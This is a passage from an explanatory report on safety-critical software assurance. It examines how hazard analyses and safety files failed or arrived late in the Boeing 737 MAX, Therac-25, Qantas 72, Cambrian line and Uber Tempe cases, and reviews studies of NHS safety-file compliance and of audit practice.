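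The investigators give different accounts of what Boeing did next. The NTSB mentions in a footnote that pilots re-evaluated the hazard in a motion simulator after the change, and that Boeing kept the same rating. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the system safety assessment covered only an edition of the requirements from before the change. The review team saw no documented analysis of any later version of the software. Boeing had decided that high-speed flight was the critical case and that adding low speeds therefore required no revision.

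Both accounts can be true if Boeing checked the change but didn't include that check in the formal assessment. Similarly, its reasons for accepting repeated activation were in a June 2016 email but not in the formal certification records. In a December 2018 presentation to the FAA, Boeing noted that its engineers and test pilots had judged several activations to be no worse than one, assuming the crew would correct the trim each time.

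This part of the analysis was out of date, and there are signs that the hazard reports were also late. The Joint Authorities Technical Review reported "a perception" that Boeing used such reports to document a design it had already settled. The panel did not present this as proven, but it gave reasons. The reports for the relevant systems were updated from those for the previous 737, and they did not appear to have helped anyone find new hazards from MCAS. Boeing described the existing design and concluded that training and procedures were enough. Its own instructions told engineers to consider removing a hazard, or protecting against it in the design, before relying on the pilot. The insulin pump's analyst did something similar by writing "user training" in the row for a tenfold overdose.

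### What Boeing told the FAA

Boeing denies that it hid MCAS. In a September 2020 letter to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, it wrote that its employees had repeatedly told the FAA about MCAS by name and described it as new. It also said that it had told regulators about the expansion to low speeds and that FAA staff had seen the expanded version in test flights. The committee accepts that some of this information reached the FAA. But it also found the 2013 plan to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to the existing speed trim system. The FAA official who agreed to remove MCAS from the manual did not know about the redesign approved that morning. The committee found no sign that anyone told the FAA about the ten-second result, though Boeing had no specific legal duty to report it.

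Boeing's documents gave the FAA little chance to influence the design. Boeing submitted its hazard assessment only when the aircraft was about to begin official certification flights, which the Joint Authorities Technical Review called "much too late". The FAA received a summary, while the important assumptions stayed in Boeing's internal papers. Boeing also failed to update the certification plans to describe the low-speed version of MCAS, and it spread its description of the system over several documents.

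The FAA was short of staff, too. Its office for overseeing Boeing had 45 people, 24 of them engineers, while about 1,500 people worked in the Boeing unit that certified aircraft on the FAA's behalf. By November 2016, the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans to that unit. The panel believed that closer FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design. It made this judgement knowing about the crashes, but it could point to specific questions that a closer review would probably have raised, such as whether the stabiliser could overpower the pilot's controls.

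Knowledge of MCAS was also incomplete inside Boeing. The chief project engineer who approved the design told the committee's staff he had not known that MCAS relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a ten-second delay could be catastrophic.

### Did Boeing break the rules or follow bad ones?

After the Lion Air crash, the FAA reviewed its certification of MCAS. In a draft it never finished, it found gaps in what Boeing had provided but no "noncompliances". Boeing's chief project engineer argued that the aircraft was safe because the company had followed the process. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure concluded instead that the rules were inadequate if an aircraft that complied with them could crash twice in five months.

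The Joint Authorities Technical Review supports each side on a different point. It found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the rules for deciding that the MAX could be certified as a version of an older aircraft. It also found that, besides breaching its own instructions on relying on pilots, Boeing had fallen short in many places of the industry development guideline it had chosen to follow.

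The NTSB put more weight on the assumptions. In its account, Boeing did the assessment and repeated it after the redesign, but never tested how pilots would cope with all the alarms at once. If that is right, repeating the assessment after every change would not alone have prevented the crashes. A simulator test without the false alarms is weak evidence here, because it could go well whether or not a crew could handle a real sensor failure.

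It is therefore too strong to say that Boeing skipped the hazard assessment as a whole, though it did skip the failure of a single sensor. The assessment had two separate flaws. The written analysis was out of date, and the evidence behind the rating was poor even for the original design.

### The return to service

Boeing began work on a software fix after the first crash but had not released it when a second MAX crashed. The MAX was then grounded for 20 months. Boeing had to produce a new safety assessment that treated the stabiliser's controls as a whole, and this time the FAA itself approved the flight control changes. A board with experts from NASA, the Air Force and the Transportation Department's Volpe Center reviewed the work. Regulators from the United States, Canada, Brazil and Europe evaluated the new training with airline pilots of varying experience.

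The FAA allowed the aircraft to fly again on November 18, 2020, on condition that airlines installed new software and made other changes:

- The software compares both angle-of-attack sensors. If they disagree by too much, it switches MCAS off for the rest of the flight.
- MCAS activates only once each time the sensors detect a high angle of attack.
- MCAS can no longer move the stabiliser so far that the pilots cannot control the nose with the column alone.
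- The two flight control computers check each other's commands to the stabiliser.
- Airlines had to separate some of the stabiliser's wiring, and pilots had to train in a simulator.

The crashes were the main reason for the first three changes. The flight recorders had shown a single false reading, repeated activation and a stabiliser that the crews could not overcome, so engineers hardly needed a new hazard analysis to find those problems. Boeing staff had also raised the first two problems before certification, without effect.

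The new wiring and the cross-check between the computers are better evidence that hazard analysis can change a design. In June 2019, FAA pilots testing a rare computer fault in a simulator found that a crew might respond too slowly to the stabiliser's movement. A later review found stabiliser wires so close together that a short circuit could move the stabiliser. In both cases, people found the hazard by looking for it and changed the aircraft, though neither fault had caused a crash.

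But it took two crashes to create the conditions for that work. Boeing could not deliver the aircraft until regulators were satisfied, so fixing a hazard no longer threatened the schedule in the same way. During the grounding, outsiders could also reopen a question about a faulty sensor that engineers had been able to close in a single meeting in 2016, and could refuse to approve the answer.

### What changed in the rules

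In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which required the FAA to write rules for assessing the safety of every significant change to an existing type of airliner. The maker must consider how the change affects the whole aircraft, use realistic pilot response times, update the assessment after each further significant change, and give the FAA the underlying data and assumptions. The act also bars the FAA from delegating approval of a critical design feature until the agency has checked the maker's assumptions about human behaviour. These requirements closely match what went wrong with the MAX.

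The FAA took longer to update its general rule on safety assessments, publishing the new version in August 2024. An advisory group had recommended an update in 2001, and in 2019 the Joint Authorities Technical Review complained that the delay let companies rely on "geriatric guidance". The regulation now requires that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, and it puts more emphasis on faults that can stay hidden until a second one occurs. Also in 2024, the FAA began requiring aircraft makers to set up safety management systems, which are company-wide procedures for finding and controlling risks.

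The ban on single failures would not by itself have required a second sensor for MCAS, because Boeing had not rated an unwanted activation as catastrophic. That rating still depends on how the manufacturer expects pilots to respond. For a case like the MAX, the more important reform requires manufacturers to use realistic pilot response times and show the FAA where they came from.

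## What do investigations of other software accidents show?

Boeing assessed the danger of MCAS early but got it wrong, partly because nobody had tested its assumption about pilots. In other software accidents, the safety work failed in different ways. The maker of a radiotherapy machine left software errors out of its analysis. Airbus worked carefully for years but missed a rare combination of faults. A rail supplier identified the relevant hazard but tested the wrong thing. Uber was testing driverless cars on public roads without a formal safety plan.

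### A fault tree without the software

The Therac-25 treated cancer with beams of electrons or X-rays. Eleven were in use in the United States and Canada. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machines gave massive overdoses to six patients, some of whom died. According to Leveson's *Medical Devices*, nobody officially investigated the accidents, so information about how the maker developed the software is incomplete. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) gives the fullest account, drawn from lawsuits and government records.

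Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), the maker of the Therac-25, had helped build an earlier machine, the Therac-20. The Therac-20 had separate circuits to monitor the beam and mechanical interlocks to stop the machine from firing in an unsafe state. In the Therac-25, AECL gave much of this work to the computer and left out some of the hardware. One programmer wrote the software over several years, reusing parts from an older model. The software's tasks shared data without proper coordination, so the result could depend on which task ran first. Leveson and Turner found that these flaws, called race conditions, played an important part in the accidents.

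AECL analysed the machine's safety in March 1983, a few months after the commercial version became available and seven years after the first prototype. It drew a fault tree but assumed that testing had reduced programming errors, and it explicitly left out any that remained. The only computer failures it considered were those caused by faulty hardware or random disturbances, such as electromagnetic noise. The tree still contained a box labelled "Computer selects wrong energy", which AECL gave a probability of 10⁻¹¹, or one in a hundred billion. It gave "Computer selects wrong mode" a probability of 4 × 10⁻⁹, or four in a billion, and justified neither number.

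Assigning probabilities this small can hide a hazard. When any one of several causes can produce an outcome, which a fault tree shows as an OR gate, the probability of the outcome is roughly the sum of their probabilities. A cause rated at one in a hundred billion therefore adds almost nothing to the total, and anyone using AECL's tree to decide where the machine needed more protection would have passed over it.

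AECL remained confident in its machine after the first accidents. When a physicist in Georgia asked whether the machine could fire electrons without the scanning that spreads the beam, AECL's engineers told him it could not. In February 1986, the company told a clinic in Yakima, Washington, that an overdose was impossible. It told a hospital in Tyler, Texas, the same thing in March, and the hospital put its machine back into service on April 7. Four days later, the machine overdosed another patient there. No one found a software fault until after that overdose.

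FDA declared the Therac-25 defective in May 1986, and AECL finished a new safety analysis in November 1988. According to *Safety analysis of the Therac-25*, the company now assumed a software failure rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour, or once in 10,000 hours. AECL had clearly stopped treating software failure as practically impossible, although the old and new figures aren't strictly comparable because the old ones had no stated time period. The new figure was still crude because AECL used it for every kind of software error.

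AECL also hired an outside consultant to inspect the code that controlled the most dangerous functions. The consultant found no path through the scanning and energy-selection code that would make the machine behave wrongly, but the code was so complex and the time so short that this result gave little confidence. AECL therefore fitted interlocks that worked independently of the computer. It treated the consultant's failure to find a fault as weak evidence of safety, a caution it had not applied to test results in its 1983 analysis of the same machine.

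The second analysis recommended ten hardware changes, but it wasn't the only reason for them. Canada's radiation regulator had asked for more hardware interlocks in November 1985, after two overdoses, and AECL recalled the machine for extensive redesign in 1987, before the analysis was complete. The analysis may have helped AECL decide which interlocks to add.

The 1983 analysis came too late and left out software errors. The omission was the more serious flaw, because an analysis done in 1976 on the same assumptions would also have missed the danger. The remedy AECL eventually chose also depends on keeping the backup separate from the software. Leveson, looking back after 30 years in *The Therac-25*, found that software often controls the hardware backups that remain.

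### A rare fault in a well-tested aircraft

On October 7, 2008, Qantas flight 72 was cruising at 37,000 feet between Singapore and Perth when one of the Airbus A330's three air data units began sending bursts of false readings. These units supply the aircraft's other systems with its speed, altitude and angle of attack. Two minutes later, the flight control computers responded to the false angles by pushing the nose down. The movement injured at least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew. Twelve people were seriously injured. At least 60 passengers were seated without their seat belts fastened.

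False angle-of-attack readings also set off MCAS, but the A330's designers had not relied on a single sensor. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) took three years to work out what had happened. Its report, *In-flight upset* (2011), describes the computers' method of processing the angle readings as generally very effective. The method failed only when one unit sent several false spikes 1.2 seconds apart. The unit had probably labelled one measurement as another, for example by sending out an altitude marked as an angle.

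Airbus had done extensive safety work on this system, much of it before anyone built the computers. Its engineers wrote the requirements in a formal language so they could generate simulations directly from the design. One simulator let engineers set several hundred inputs, including readings from the air data units, and watch the effect. They later tested the real computers on a full-size rig and in flight, and the design stayed open to change until they had finished these evaluations. The software also had to meet the strictest level of DO-178A, an earlier version of today's aviation software standard.

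The investigators nevertheless concluded that Airbus's safety assessment in the early 1990s had not fully considered what frequent data spikes from an air data unit could do. The failure modes and effects analysis by the unit's maker also did not identify the spikes, according to Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Airbus A330-303 VH-QPA, Tuesday 7 October 2008*. Each omission probably made the other harder to notice. Airbus had no warning from its supplier that a unit could fail this way, and the supplier's analysts had less reason to worry about short spikes if they expected the aircraft's computers to reject them.

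The failure was extremely rare. The ATSB knew of three occasions when this type of unit had produced such spikes, in more than 128 million hours of operation. One of them led to a dive, in over 28 million flight hours on the A330 and its sister model, the A340, which is a rate of about 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ per flight hour. European guidance at the time set a limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour for a "hazardous" failure, which could seriously injure or kill a small proportion of those on board, and 10⁻⁹ for a "catastrophic" one.

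The injuries on flight 72 seem to fit the "hazardous" category, so the fleet's record was within the limit despite the software flaw. One event is not enough to establish the true rate, which could be several times higher or lower. But the calculation shows that an aircraft can meet a numerical safety target and still contain a design error that injures more than a hundred people.

CAPA (2009), an aviation news service, reported that Airbus was already changing the flight control software by November 2009, when investigators still did not know why the unit had sent false data. Airbus did not need to know the cause, because the computers had to handle the spikes regardless. The unit's maker also improved how well its equipment detected bad data.

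Of the five outcomes, this analysis was in time but wrong, because it was incomplete. An earlier deadline or another signature would have helped little. Engineers could presumably have found the flaw by simulating spikes at the right interval, but they would have had to think of testing that combination out of a vast number of possible ones. The ATSB notes that nobody can guarantee that all the requirements of a complex system are correct, so designers add redundancy to limit the effect of mistakes. The A330 had two more air data units for redundancy, but the flaw was in the software that used their readings.

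### A check that failed along with the system

Trains on the Cambrian lines in Wales run without lineside signals. Since 2011, a control centre has sent each train its permitted speed by radio. On the evening of October 19, 2017, the computer that sends these messages restarted itself, as it did 10 to 12 times a year, and lost seven temporary speed limits. Railway staff had imposed these limits so that people at level crossings would see an approaching train in time.

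A separate system called GEST should have reloaded the speed limits but did not, probably because of a corrupted database. GEST's screen still showed all seven as in force. Four trains ran without the limits the next morning, and the fourth went through a 30 km/h section at about 80 km/h. Its driver reported the problem, and there was no accident.

*Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019), from the UK's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB), traces the failure to a safety check that was not independent. European rail standards grade safety functions from level 1 to level 4. Speed limits needed level 4, but the supplier, Ansaldo STS, had designed GEST only for level 2. Its designers therefore added a human check that required signallers to compare the limits on the screen with a printed list after each restart, before they let trains run.

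This check could work only if the screen showed the limits the radio computer actually held. But the same piece of GEST's software both loaded the limits and updated the screen. When it stopped, no limits reached the radio computer, and the screen kept showing the old ones. As a result, the signallers approved an unsafe railway even though they did their job correctly.

The hazard analysis came close to preventing this. Ansaldo's engineers had considered that GEST might fail to apply the limits or display them correctly. They wrote a safety requirement that the screen must always agree with the radio computer, and recorded a link from it to "test 27". An auditor checking traceability would have found the hazard, requirement and test all connected. But test 27 would not have shown whether the requirement held when part of the software failed.

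RAIB could not establish why the hazard analysis missed the shared software, but it found that nobody had written down the need for separate data paths. Engineers in France wrote the software requirements, and their colleagues in Spain, who built the product from them, probably did not know that the signallers' check depended on keeping the paths separate. Leveson and Turner observed in 1993 that most computer-related accidents come from errors in requirements, such as omissions, rather than in coding. The Cambrian line fits this pattern better than the Therac-25, which was an exception.

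Another weakness of the safety case was that, for GEST, it relied on a version of the product that was still under development for a French high-speed line. Ansaldo wrote that the French product met its safety requirements, and Network Rail, which owns the Welsh line, countersigned the report. Before the French line opened, its engineers moved the speed limits into memory that survives a restart. They did this so that track workers would not have to check the limits by hand, but the change happened to remove the hazard too. Ansaldo could have made the same change in Wales but thought the signallers' check was enough.

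An independent assessor, Lloyd's Register Rail, raised a concern in its most serious category because it had seen no full independent assessment of the French version. Ansaldo replied that the French customer had not required a safety case for GEST itself, and sent that customer's review of the wider system instead. The assessor accepted the review and closed the matter. RAIB believes a rigorous safety case for GEST would probably have exposed the flaw. The company that took over Ansaldo disputes that such a safety case was possible, because GEST ran on commercially available hardware and software.

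In this case, the hazard analysis was done in time but was wrong, the borrowed evidence went out of date, and GEST had no safety case. Network Rail's reviewers had too little experience with the technology to make up for these gaps.

The first correction was a procedure that required staff to enter the limits by hand after every restart and send out a test train to confirm them. RAIB asked for a technical solution so that safety would no longer depend on such procedures. ORR's *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2020), a letter from the rail regulator, recorded that the supplier had completed the recommended review of its safety processes, while work on the technical solution continued. By March 2024, more than six years after the incident, the regulator had also closed the recommendation for a technical solution, according to Stewart's *Loss of safety critical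 signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2024).

### A test car without a safety plan

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car was driving itself, with one employee behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what the software did second by second.

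The car's radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, early enough for the car to stop. But the software never classified her as a pedestrian. It labelled her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and each time the label changed, it discarded her earlier movements. Without that record, it could not determine that she was crossing the road. Its design also did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

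The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking in such cases, because false alarms could cause violent manoeuvres. It did not warn the operator during that second. By then, the car could no longer avoid the crash without exceeding its braking limit, so it sounded an alert and began to slow gently. Uber had not designed it to brake hard only to reduce the force of an impact. The car was travelling at 39 mph just before it hit her.

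The operator had been looking down at her phone, which was streaming a television show. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate risk assessment as a contributing factor. It estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see the woman and react in time to prevent the crash.

Uber's self-driving division had more than 1,000 employees but no formal safety plan and no manager whose only job was to assess the risks of testing on public roads. The NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report* records that the division did have a technical team for system safety, though no separate division for operational safety.

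Uber also knew about the hazard. It used motorised dummies on a closed course to teach operators to watch for jaywalkers, and operators encountered real jaywalkers during tests. Its cars had travelled the route about 50,000 times. Uber was relying on operator training to control a hazard that the software could not handle.

Uber's reviews of video from inside the cars showed signs that this control was weak. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the company found 18 operators who had broken the rule against using phones. It dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. Yet it reviewed the videos infrequently, usually after someone reported a possible violation. With a working risk process, Uber would have treated those 18 cases as evidence that operators were not a reliable last defence.

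Uber also made the operator's role more important. It had switched off Volvo's built-in automatic braking because that system's radar could interfere with Uber's own. About five months before the crash, it reduced the crew from two people to one. Uber had practical reasons for both decisions, but each removed a protection against the software's known limits. A change impact analysis should have covered whether one person, watching a system that rarely failed, could make up for the loss of both protections.

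In this case the safety analysis was missing, at least for the test programme as a whole. The NTSB criticised Uber for failing to manage a foreseeable risk, not for rejecting a warning from its safety analysts. State and federal rules did little to fill the gap. Arizona required no safety submission from companies that kept a person in the car, and the federal safety self-assessment was voluntary. Uber submitted one in November 2018, after the crash.

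Uber stopped road tests for nine months and changed the software. The new version accounts for jaywalkers, keeps a record of an object's movement when its label changes, and brakes without the one-second delay, even when braking can only reduce the force of a crash. Uber also turned Volvo's automatic braking back on, restored the second crew member and set up a safety department. In the company's own simulation of the accident, the new software began braking more than four seconds before the point of impact and avoided the woman.

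### How the four cases compare

| Case | Safety work before the accident | What it missed | Outcome | Main design change afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therac-25 | Fault tree, after the commercial version was available | All programming errors | Late and wrong | Interlocks independent of the computer |
| Qantas 72 | Extensive analysis and simulation during design | Repeated false spikes from one unit | In time but incomplete | New method for processing angle readings |
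| Cambrian line | Hazard log, tests and a partly borrowed safety case | One fault could stop both the loading of limits and the check on it | In time but wrong; partly out of date; one safety case missing | Procedures first; regulator closed the request for a technical solution in 2024 |
| Uber in Tempe | Operator training and a technical safety team, but no formal safety plan | Whether one operator could make up for the software's limits | Missing | Software that expects jaywalkers and brakes sooner |

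This table can't show how common each kind of failure is, because the four accidents are unusually well documented and may not be typical. None is a clear example of managers ignoring a correct analysis that arrived on time, but such failures could still be common. Even if they made up half of all failures, a random sample of four would include none of them about one time in sixteen.

Accident reports also leave out products that had the same flaw but avoided an accident by luck. After the Therac-25 accidents, AECL found related software faults in the Therac-20, which had injured nobody because its hardware interlocks stopped the beam. The French railway removed the hazard in its version of GEST while solving a different problem. Both products had gaps in their safety work that came to light only because of an accident or incident elsewhere. Researchers who want to know how often safety files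 are missing, late or wrong also have to examine products that have not had accidents.

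## How often are required safety files missing or late, and do audits notice?

Hospitals in England run thousands of software products, and the law requires a safety file for each one. Counting these files avoids the bias in accident reports because the count includes products that have caused no known trouble. Nobody had published such a count before 2025, since no central body in the National Health Service (NHS) monitors whether hospitals follow the rules.

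### A count of NHS safety files

For *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards*, Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and two colleagues sent NHS organisations freedom of information requests, which public bodies must answer by law. They asked how many digital health technologies the organisations had in use and how many of these had the two documents the law requires, one from the maker under DCB0129 and one from the organisation itself under DCB0160. One report from the maker can serve every hospital, but each hospital must do its own assessment because the risks also depend on how its staff use the product.

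The researchers wrote to 239 organisations in early 2025. These were the trusts that run hospitals, mental health services and ambulances, and the integrated care boards that plan and pay for local care. By June, 204 had replied, and 178 of them said how many technologies they used. Their answers add up to 14,747 deployments, so a product that ten organisations use counts ten times.

| What the organisation held | Deployments | Out of | Share |
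|---|---|---|---|
| Both reports | 1,612 | 9,292 | 17.3% |
| Only the maker's report | 746 | 8,560 | 8.7% |
| Only its own report | 415 | 9,014 | 4.6% |
| Neither report | 5,982 | 8,536 | 70.1% |

The shares add up to slightly more than 100% because some organisations skipped some questions, so each row has a different total.

Oskrochi and colleagues conclude that more than 10,000 deployments lack any documented assurance. They extrapolated that number from the 5,982 they counted among the 8,536 deployments with complete data, assuming that the rest were similar. That assumption may be wrong, but even if every deployment with incomplete data had at least one report, 41% of all 14,747 deployments would still have neither, a high share for a document that the law requires. If none of the deployments with incomplete data had a report, the share would be 83%.

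Compliance varied widely between organisations. The median organisation had both reports for 25.6% of its deployments. The overall share is lower because organisations with many technologies tended to do worse. Thirteen organisations had both reports for everything they used, and the largest of these used 50 technologies. More than half of the organisations in the study used 50 or fewer, so the rules don't seem impossible to follow.

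The organisations' own counts are the weakest part of the data. Trusts reported between three and 1,115 technologies, and one counted only its "five core EPR systems" (electronic patient records). Defining technologies narrowly makes a trust look better. If a trust had full reports for five main systems and none for 95 smaller ones, it would report 100% coverage by counting only the five, and 5% by counting them all. The researchers therefore think the real gap is larger than the one they measured.

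The gap could also look too large if hospitals failed to file reports that makers had written. One organisation replied that it did not ask for the maker's report when it bought software. It expected suppliers to provide the report anyway but kept no record of it. In such cases the maker may have done a thorough analysis. This would not explain why the second document is missing, because the hospital should have written that one itself.

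Two of the four researchers could gain if hospitals took the rules more seriously. Oskrochi works as a paid clinical safety officer for digital health companies, and Keith Grimes owns a consultancy that sells clinical safety services to companies and the NHS. But the figures came from the hospitals, which had little reason to exaggerate their own failings, and anyone can send them the same questions.

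### Why the reports were missing

Some organisations had decided to write the documents late. One started its clinical safety work in 2022 and applied it only to new systems and upgrades. Another reviewed older systems when they were developed further or when a serious incident occurred. Under the second policy, a hazard in an older system that is not being developed may go unexamined until it harms a patient.

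In October 2024, a council of NHS clinical safety officers defended a milder version of this approach, arguing that an old system probably poses less risk if it has run for many years without problems. Oskrochi and colleagues reply that some faults stay hidden for years. An error in one version of QRISK2, a calculator of heart disease risk, went undiscovered or uncorrected for seven years and affected at least 260,000 people. A fault in the national breast screening system lasted nine years and affected 122,000 women.

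The two sides are partly talking about different faults. If a pump regularly delivered ten times the intended dose, nurses would notice within days, so years without complaints are good evidence that it doesn't. But a patient who has a heart attack after receiving a wrong risk score looks like any other patient with a heart attack, so years without complaints are much weaker evidence against this kind of fault. The two examples show that a hospital can't rely on a lack of complaints, but not that a safety case would have found the errors.

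In August 2026, BMJ Group, a medical publisher, summarised a follow-up analysis by the same researchers. The analysis has slightly higher totals, with 211 replies and 14,848 technologies, but the shares are about the same. It adds data on clinical safety officers, the clinicians who must oversee these assessments. The 163 organisations that gave their officers' hours averaged the equivalent of one full-time officer, with trusts averaging 1.3 and care boards 0.4.

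Trusts other than ambulance trusts reported an average of 107 technologies each. If 1.3 officers reviewed each technology once a year, they would have less than three working days for each. The real figure is probably lower, because many officers fitted the work around another job. Eleven organisations had given the work to a senior leader, such as the chief nurse. Officers typically receive only nine to 12 hours of training, according to Oskrochi and colleagues.

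The follow-up identifies four causes of poor compliance: organisations misunderstood the standards, had weak oversight, had poor processes for checking products, and treated the safety officer's role as an extra duty. The researchers drew these causes from comments that organisations had added to their replies, so they could not ask further questions, but the causes fit the numbers. An officer who has two days for a product and no authority over its purchase can fill in a template, but will struggle to stop a senior manager from buying the product.

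### What the count leaves out

The NHS study counts documents but does not measure their quality or whether they changed anything. Oskrochi and colleagues know of some safety cases that would count as complete but did not serve their purpose. Some were barely adapted from a template, some were not updated after the product changed, and some were taken from another hospital without being fitted to the new one. Of the five outcomes, the study separates only missing documents from the rest, so a hospital with an excellent safety case and one with a copied safety case both count as assured.

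The maker should do its analysis during development, when it can still add a dose limit or redesign a screen. A hospital usually first sees the product after those decisions have been made. Its assessment can still change the settings, ward procedures or the decision to buy, but it is unlikely to change the code. The missing hospital reports are therefore a problem for safe use, while the missing makers' reports are more directly relevant to design.

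The study also doesn't measure how many of the existing reports were late. Researchers could find out by asking hospitals for the date of each product's first safety report and the date staff began using the product. A report dated after the start of use would be late. To judge whether the maker's report was late, researchers would also need to know when the maker settled the design, which a hospital can't tell them.

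### Links that reviewers could not follow

A file can exist and still be of little use to the person who has to check it. Mader, Jones and colleagues (2013), in *Strategic Traceability for Safety-Critical Projects*, examined the traceability information in ten submissions that manufacturers had prepared for FDA. They found nine widespread problems, which made it harder for reviewers to judge the products' safety in good time. (These were nine kinds of problem and not nine defective submissions.)

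A reviewer of the insulin pump would want to start at the hazard "pump delivers ten times the intended dose", find the requirement for a dose limit, and then find the test in which the pump refused 25 units. If the link to the test is missing, the company may never have tested the limit, or it may have tested it and forgotten to record the link. The reviewer can't tell which from the file and has to ask. Mader and colleagues write that weak traceability information casts "doubt rather than confidence" on the product.

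Ten submissions are too few to estimate how common such problems are, and device makers may have improved since 2013. But the companies had prepared these files for a regulator whose approval they needed, so they had a strong reason to get them right. Their internal files may well have been worse.

Even when every link is present, an engineer may have added them all at the end of the project. Links added then make the file easier to review, but they are too late to help anyone notice a missing control during design. A link can also lead to the wrong test, as with "test 27" on the Cambrian line.

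### Engineers who fill in the forms

*Practitioners' Perspectives on Change Impact Analysis for Safety-Critical Software* reports interviews with 14 engineers, ten of them developers, in the Swedish and Indian teams of one company. The company's control system has more than a million lines of code and dates from the 1980s. Before developers commit a change, they must fill in a form with a dozen questions, such as which modules, documents and tests the change affects. The forms become part of the safety case that the company presents to an outside assessor.

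A developer at this company completed about one form a week, at one to two hours each, or 50 to 100 hours a year. Most of the engineers thought the analysis was important, but one said that for some issues it was "just worthless stuff, done for the process". Another had seen newcomers fill in answers just to move an issue along. The general difficulty the engineers mentioned most often was motivation, meaning that they or their colleagues didn't understand why the company required so much analysis.

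The time an engineer spends on a form is a poor guide to its quality. Some engineers said they could finish one in five minutes, while a colleague in India said even a quick one took an hour or two "if you fill it in honestly, without copy-paste". But copying can be legitimate when the same bug affects several versions of the product, because the developer can reuse much of the first analysis. An auditor who sees ten nearly identical forms would have to look at the code to know whether the developer had reused a good analysis or skipped the analysis altogether.

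One senior developer said the exploratory work behind a form would take almost as long without the formal analysis, so for that developer the form mostly records thinking that would have happened anyway. Still, senior engineers tended to value the analysis somewhat more than juniors did, and some remembered fixes that had introduced new bugs when the process was less formal. This supports the idea that the forms prevent some mistakes, but the difference between senior and junior engineers was slight and based on only 14 people.

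The company also did its most detailed analysis late in each project. During main development, engineers wrote one large analysis covering the new features as a group. Once they had declared the code complete, every bug fix needed its own analysis. This makes sense if the aim is to catch side effects just before release. It is less useful for changing the product's structure, which the team has already built by then.

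Few people seem to have checked the answers. One engineer admitted he doubted whether his own were true and said, "I am the judge." A junior developer thought colleagues didn't take the forms seriously and wanted someone to review each one before submission, as already happened with code.

The researchers also tried to measure the work using the company's database. They recorded the time between an issue being assigned and the first version of the form, and how often developers changed the form afterwards. None of the engineers accepted the first measure, because an issue could wait while they worked on something else. A few liked the second, but others said that many of their changes corrected typing errors. One said people made these errors because they rushed, as the software closed after a few minutes without saving. An auditor who relied on the database could easily mistake spelling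 corrections for changes to the safety assessment.

Gleirscher and Nyokabi (2018), in *Safety Practice and its Practitioners*, analysed survey answers from 124 people who work on safety-critical systems. They concluded that safety decisions depend mainly on expert opinion and "project memory", roughly what a team has learnt from its work so far. This suggests that safety files are not the main basis for engineers' decisions. They also found no evidence that people typically treat safety as a matter of weighing costs against benefits.

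These answers don't show that engineers ignore the files, because a team's memory may include old hazard logs and an expert's opinion may come from years of writing them. The respondents were also describing their own profession, and few people would readily write in an online questionnaire that their company weighs injuries against money. The survey does fit the interviews in one way. If the important knowledge is in people's heads, someone who reads only the file will miss some of the reasons for a design, including some good ones.

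### What auditors look at

Outside auditors are supposed to catch missing and careless files. Much of the research on whether they do comes from workplace safety, where auditors examine how a company protects its staff. In *Auditing Industrial Safety Management*, Bjelle and Sydnes studied emergency preparations at three Norwegian companies. Norwegian law requires many industrial companies to be able to handle fires, injuries and toxic leaks until the public emergency services arrive, and the Norwegian Industrial Safety Organisation checks that they can.

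In early 2016, Bjelle watched the same auditor inspect all three companies and interviewed ten employees and three auditors. The auditor noticed that two of the companies had no relevant contingency plan and that the third couldn't prove it had updated its plan within the past year, as the rules require.

But employees at the two companies without plans said that auditors had previously been shown false documents, including contingency plans. One of them thought it was too easy to pass an audit with "fancy documents" that did not reflect what the company could do in an emergency. These audits were therefore much less likely to catch a company that invented a plan for the audit than one that admitted it had none.

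The auditor also interviewed people and inspected the sites, but most of the interview time went to managers and most of the discussion was about the formal documents. The workers who would have to fight a fire were less involved, and nobody ran a live exercise. Seven of the ten employees said the audits paid too much attention to documents, but two of the three auditors disagreed.

The companies with missing plans had still made some preparations. Workers discussed risks before new projects and changed their procedures without writing the changes down, and new staff learnt from experienced colleagues. Employees said they felt prepared. They may have been right, but people at a company with bad habits could feel just as prepared. An exercise would have been a better test than either the employees' confidence or a plan.

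Norwegian figures show that audit results are hard to interpret. In 2015, about half of the organisation's 262 ordinary inspections found a breach of the rules. Of the 291 formal findings, 15% concerned risk assessments and another 15% contingency plans. In 2016, up to November 20, the auditors found breaches in 162 of 209 audits, or 78%. Norwegian industry is unlikely to have become so much more dangerous in a year. The auditors may have visited different companies or applied the rules more strictly, and either could raise the breach rate without any change in safety.

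After a finding, a company normally had to send the auditor documents describing its proposed fix. The auditor returned within a year only in serious cases. Employees at all three companies said they took findings seriously, but two people at one company said some problems had remained since the previous audit three years earlier. A company can thus respond to a finding with only a written plan, and the auditor may not learn for years whether it did anything more.

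The study covered only three companies and one auditor, too few to show how Norwegian audits work in general. It is more useful for the admission about false documents, which a questionnaire from the regulator would probably not have produced.

### Audits before accidents

Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae (2024), in *How audits fail according to accident investigations*, looked at audits that had come before disasters. They read 44 reports on major accidents and collected the passages in which investigators described what a better audit could have done. They found nine kinds of failure and sorted them into four groups:

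- Auditors misjudged how serious a threat was.
- They did too little about known problems that were getting worse.
- People were confused about the purpose and scope of the audit.
- Auditors paid too little attention to critical hazards. Some concentrated on paperwork, and others missed the threat while praising the company's performance.

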